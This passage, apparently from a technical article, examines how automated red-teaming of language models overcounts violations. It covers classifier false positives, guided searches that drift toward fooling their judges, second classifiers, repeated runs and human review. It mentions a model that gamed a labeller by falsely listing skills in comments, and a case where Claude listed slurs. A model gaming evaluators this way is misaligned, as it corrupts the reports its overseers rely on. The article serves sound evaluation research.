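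The researchers report that the 19 violations contradict 6 of the 9 refusal claims that the seeds covered. Four of those six contradictions depend on a single response. The four claims are about Claude and mental health, and the reviewers confirmed only one violation by Claude on that subject. That response counts four times because the researchers had linked its seed to all four claims. If the reviewers had rejected it, the result would have been 2 of 9.

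Another single response contradicts a fifth claim, but this case is open to dispute. The seed was a request for slurs that the user could direct at one ethnic group. The mutated prompt was a question about which slurs "will be used" against a different group. Claude listed some and suggested that the list might help with education or content moderation, and it did so again in all four repeat runs. But a moderator could well ask the mutated question and would be unlikely to make the original request, so the mutation arguably changed the intent. The claim also fits this case poorly, because it comes from a report on how Claude answers multiple-choice questions about social bias.

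The true violation rate is unknown. Nobody checked the 3,105 unflagged tests, and if 1 percent of them were violations, there would be 31 more, exceeding the 19 the reviewers confirmed. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the flagged cases, with a kappa of 0.557. If every response they left as unclear or without consensus were a violation, the count would rise from 19 to 41, or 1.2 percent of all tests.

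### Searches that exploit the classifier

LEST generated its mutations without using the responses. A guided search uses the responses to choose its next prompts, and it rewards a prompt equally whether the flagged response is a real violation or a false positive.

Suppose 1,000 random prompts produce 10 true violations and 20 false flags, and the search mutates all 30 of these prompts equally often. A mutation of a truly successful prompt produces another violation 30 percent of the time. A mutation of a misleading prompt misleads the judge again 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the confusing phrase usually survives the rewording. The ratio of false to true flags is 2 to 1 at the start, and in the next generation it is

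(20 × 0.6) / (10 × 0.3) = 4

The ratio of false flags to true violations doubles with every generation and reaches 16 to 1 after three. If true violations were easier to reproduce, the same search would gradually weed out the false flags. A tester usually can't tell in advance which will happen.

Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for varied prompts that draw unsafe responses, at first went wrong in this way. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on it, describes the problem in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of AI systems that met an objective in unintended ways. The search originally favoured prompts whose responses a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. It produced text so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the search's archive filled up with prompts that didn't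 work. The team switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them, which Samvelyan found more resilient. He gives no error rates for either version.

A generator can also distort the record of what its tests cover. In another account that Dharna and colleagues collected, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that falsely listed skills as required. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the archive appeared to cover nearly every combination of skills. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. For the same reason, a tester who uses generated scenarios should be wary of letting the judge see the generator's own description of what each scenario tests.

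The largest human check is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares several automated methods for drawing harmful responses from four models. People labelled 6,642 responses that one classifier had already flagged. One of the methods samples up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Even a classifier that wrongly flags only one acceptable response in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one if it checks 10,000 acceptable responses. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. They also followed several searches step by step and found that people did not judge the responses to be consistently more harmful as the searches went on.

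Guided search does not always favour responses that the judge has flagged by mistake. The psychologists who rated EvoTox's results found the answers to its evolved prompts far more toxic than the answers to the original questions. The judge in EMBERS, which also uses guided search, was usually right. Establishing this required human checking in both cases.

### A second classifier

One remedy is to apply a second classifier only to the results of the search, so that the search can't adapt to that classifier's mistakes. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* shows how well this can work for ordinary programs. The researchers generated tests for programming tasks and used one program that a competition site had accepted to supply the correct outputs. By that standard, adding mutations helped the tests catch 11 to 13 percentage points more of the faulty programs.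 The researchers then froze the selected tests and ran them on other accepted programs. After they removed every test on which the accepted programs disagreed, the effect of adding mutations was between −1.5 and +2.2 points. They did not replace the removed tests, since choosing replacements would have made the check part of the search.

A single additional program exposed most of the false gain, presumably because different people had written the programs and made different mistakes. Language model classifiers are less independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the classifiers were sometimes nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people. Three classifiers were right 51 to 59 percent of the time on a balanced set of flagged responses, but only 17 to 30 percent of the time when all the other classifiers were wrong. Their overall accuracy was close to chance partly because another classifier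 had already selected the responses, and obvious refusals had dropped out. It is therefore a good guide to how they would perform as a second check, but a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary responses.

Suppose a second classifier reviews LEST's 312 flagged cases and upholds 90 percent of the 19 true violations and 10 percent of the 293 false ones. About 17 true and 29 false cases remain, so 37 percent of the remaining cases are true. If the second classifier makes many of the same errors as the first classifiers and upholds 70 percent of the false cases, 205 of those remain and only 8 percent of the remaining cases are true. LEST already used a majority vote of three classifiers, which did not prevent the false flags.

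*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses a second classifier differently, to detect when selection is exploiting the first. A program generated several responses, discarded those that the classifier Llama Guard labelled unsafe, and chose the one that scored highest on a separate measure of quality. With more candidates, the program more often chose a response that passed Llama Guard but was classified as unsafe by HarmBench's classifier. With a different measure of quality, the trend reversed. Growing disagreement between two classifiers is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which of them is right. HarmBench's classifier was only 45 percent accurate on one group of responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

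Testers also need to check the second classifier on cases they did not use to develop it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people on 80 percent of a small set, but it agreed with them on 51.9 percent of the full set.

A classifier that reads only the response can't detect that a mutation has changed the question, so the tester needs a separate check that compares the mutated question with its seed. *HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) did this in a test for social bias by discarding mutated sentences whose grammatical structure differed from the original. By that standard, about 91 percent of the apparent bias errors from unchecked mutations were false. But no person confirmed that those sentences were invalid, and a structural check would accept a mutation that replaced "party" with "funeral". LEST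 also filtered its mutations automatically, and most of its false flags came from prompts that had passed the filters.

### Repeated runs

Repeating a flagged prompt shows whether the response was a fluke. LEST reran all 312 flagged cases four times, and the classifiers labelled about 80 percent of the new responses as complying with the prompt. That alone would suggest that most of the violations were real and stable, but people confirmed only 6 percent. False positives can also recur, because a target will answer a harmless question every time, and a classifier that misreads one polite refusal will probably misread the next.

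Repeated runs are more useful after people have confirmed a violation, because they show how often it happens. The tester should leave the original run out of that estimate, because the prompt was listed only because that run produced a bad answer. For example, if a prompt draws a bad answer 10 percent of the time and four repeats produce none, including the original run would give a rate of 20 percent.

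### Human review

People can catch both kinds of error if they read the question before the response. LEST's order saves work because reviewers can skip the response when the question has clearly changed. Mixing in unflagged cases without marking them would also help, since reviewers who know that a classifier flagged every case may trust it too much or too little. Li and colleagues hid the names of the tools and models from their reviewers for a similar reason. Their two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.83, well above LEST's 0.557, but they were mostly judging facts. Reviewers will leave more cases unresolved on normative questions, and a tester can report these separately instead of forcing a verdict.

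Reviewers also need to read some unflagged cases to estimate how many violations the classifiers missed. Suppose LEST's reviewers had read 300 of the 3,105 unflagged tests, chosen at random. Each violation they found would represent about ten among all the unflagged tests. If they found three, the estimate would be 31 missed violations, and the total would rise from 19 to 50, or 1.5 percent of the tests. With only three found, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 90. Even if they found none, the classifiers could still have missed up to about 30.

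Reviewers can narrow that range by reading more of the tests in which the classifiers are likely to have missed a violation. With three classifiers, those are the tests in which one labelled the response as compliance and the other two labelled it as a refusal. Reviewers might read half of these and a twentieth of the tests in which all three labelled the response as a refusal. Each violation found in the first group would then count as two, and each in the second as twenty.
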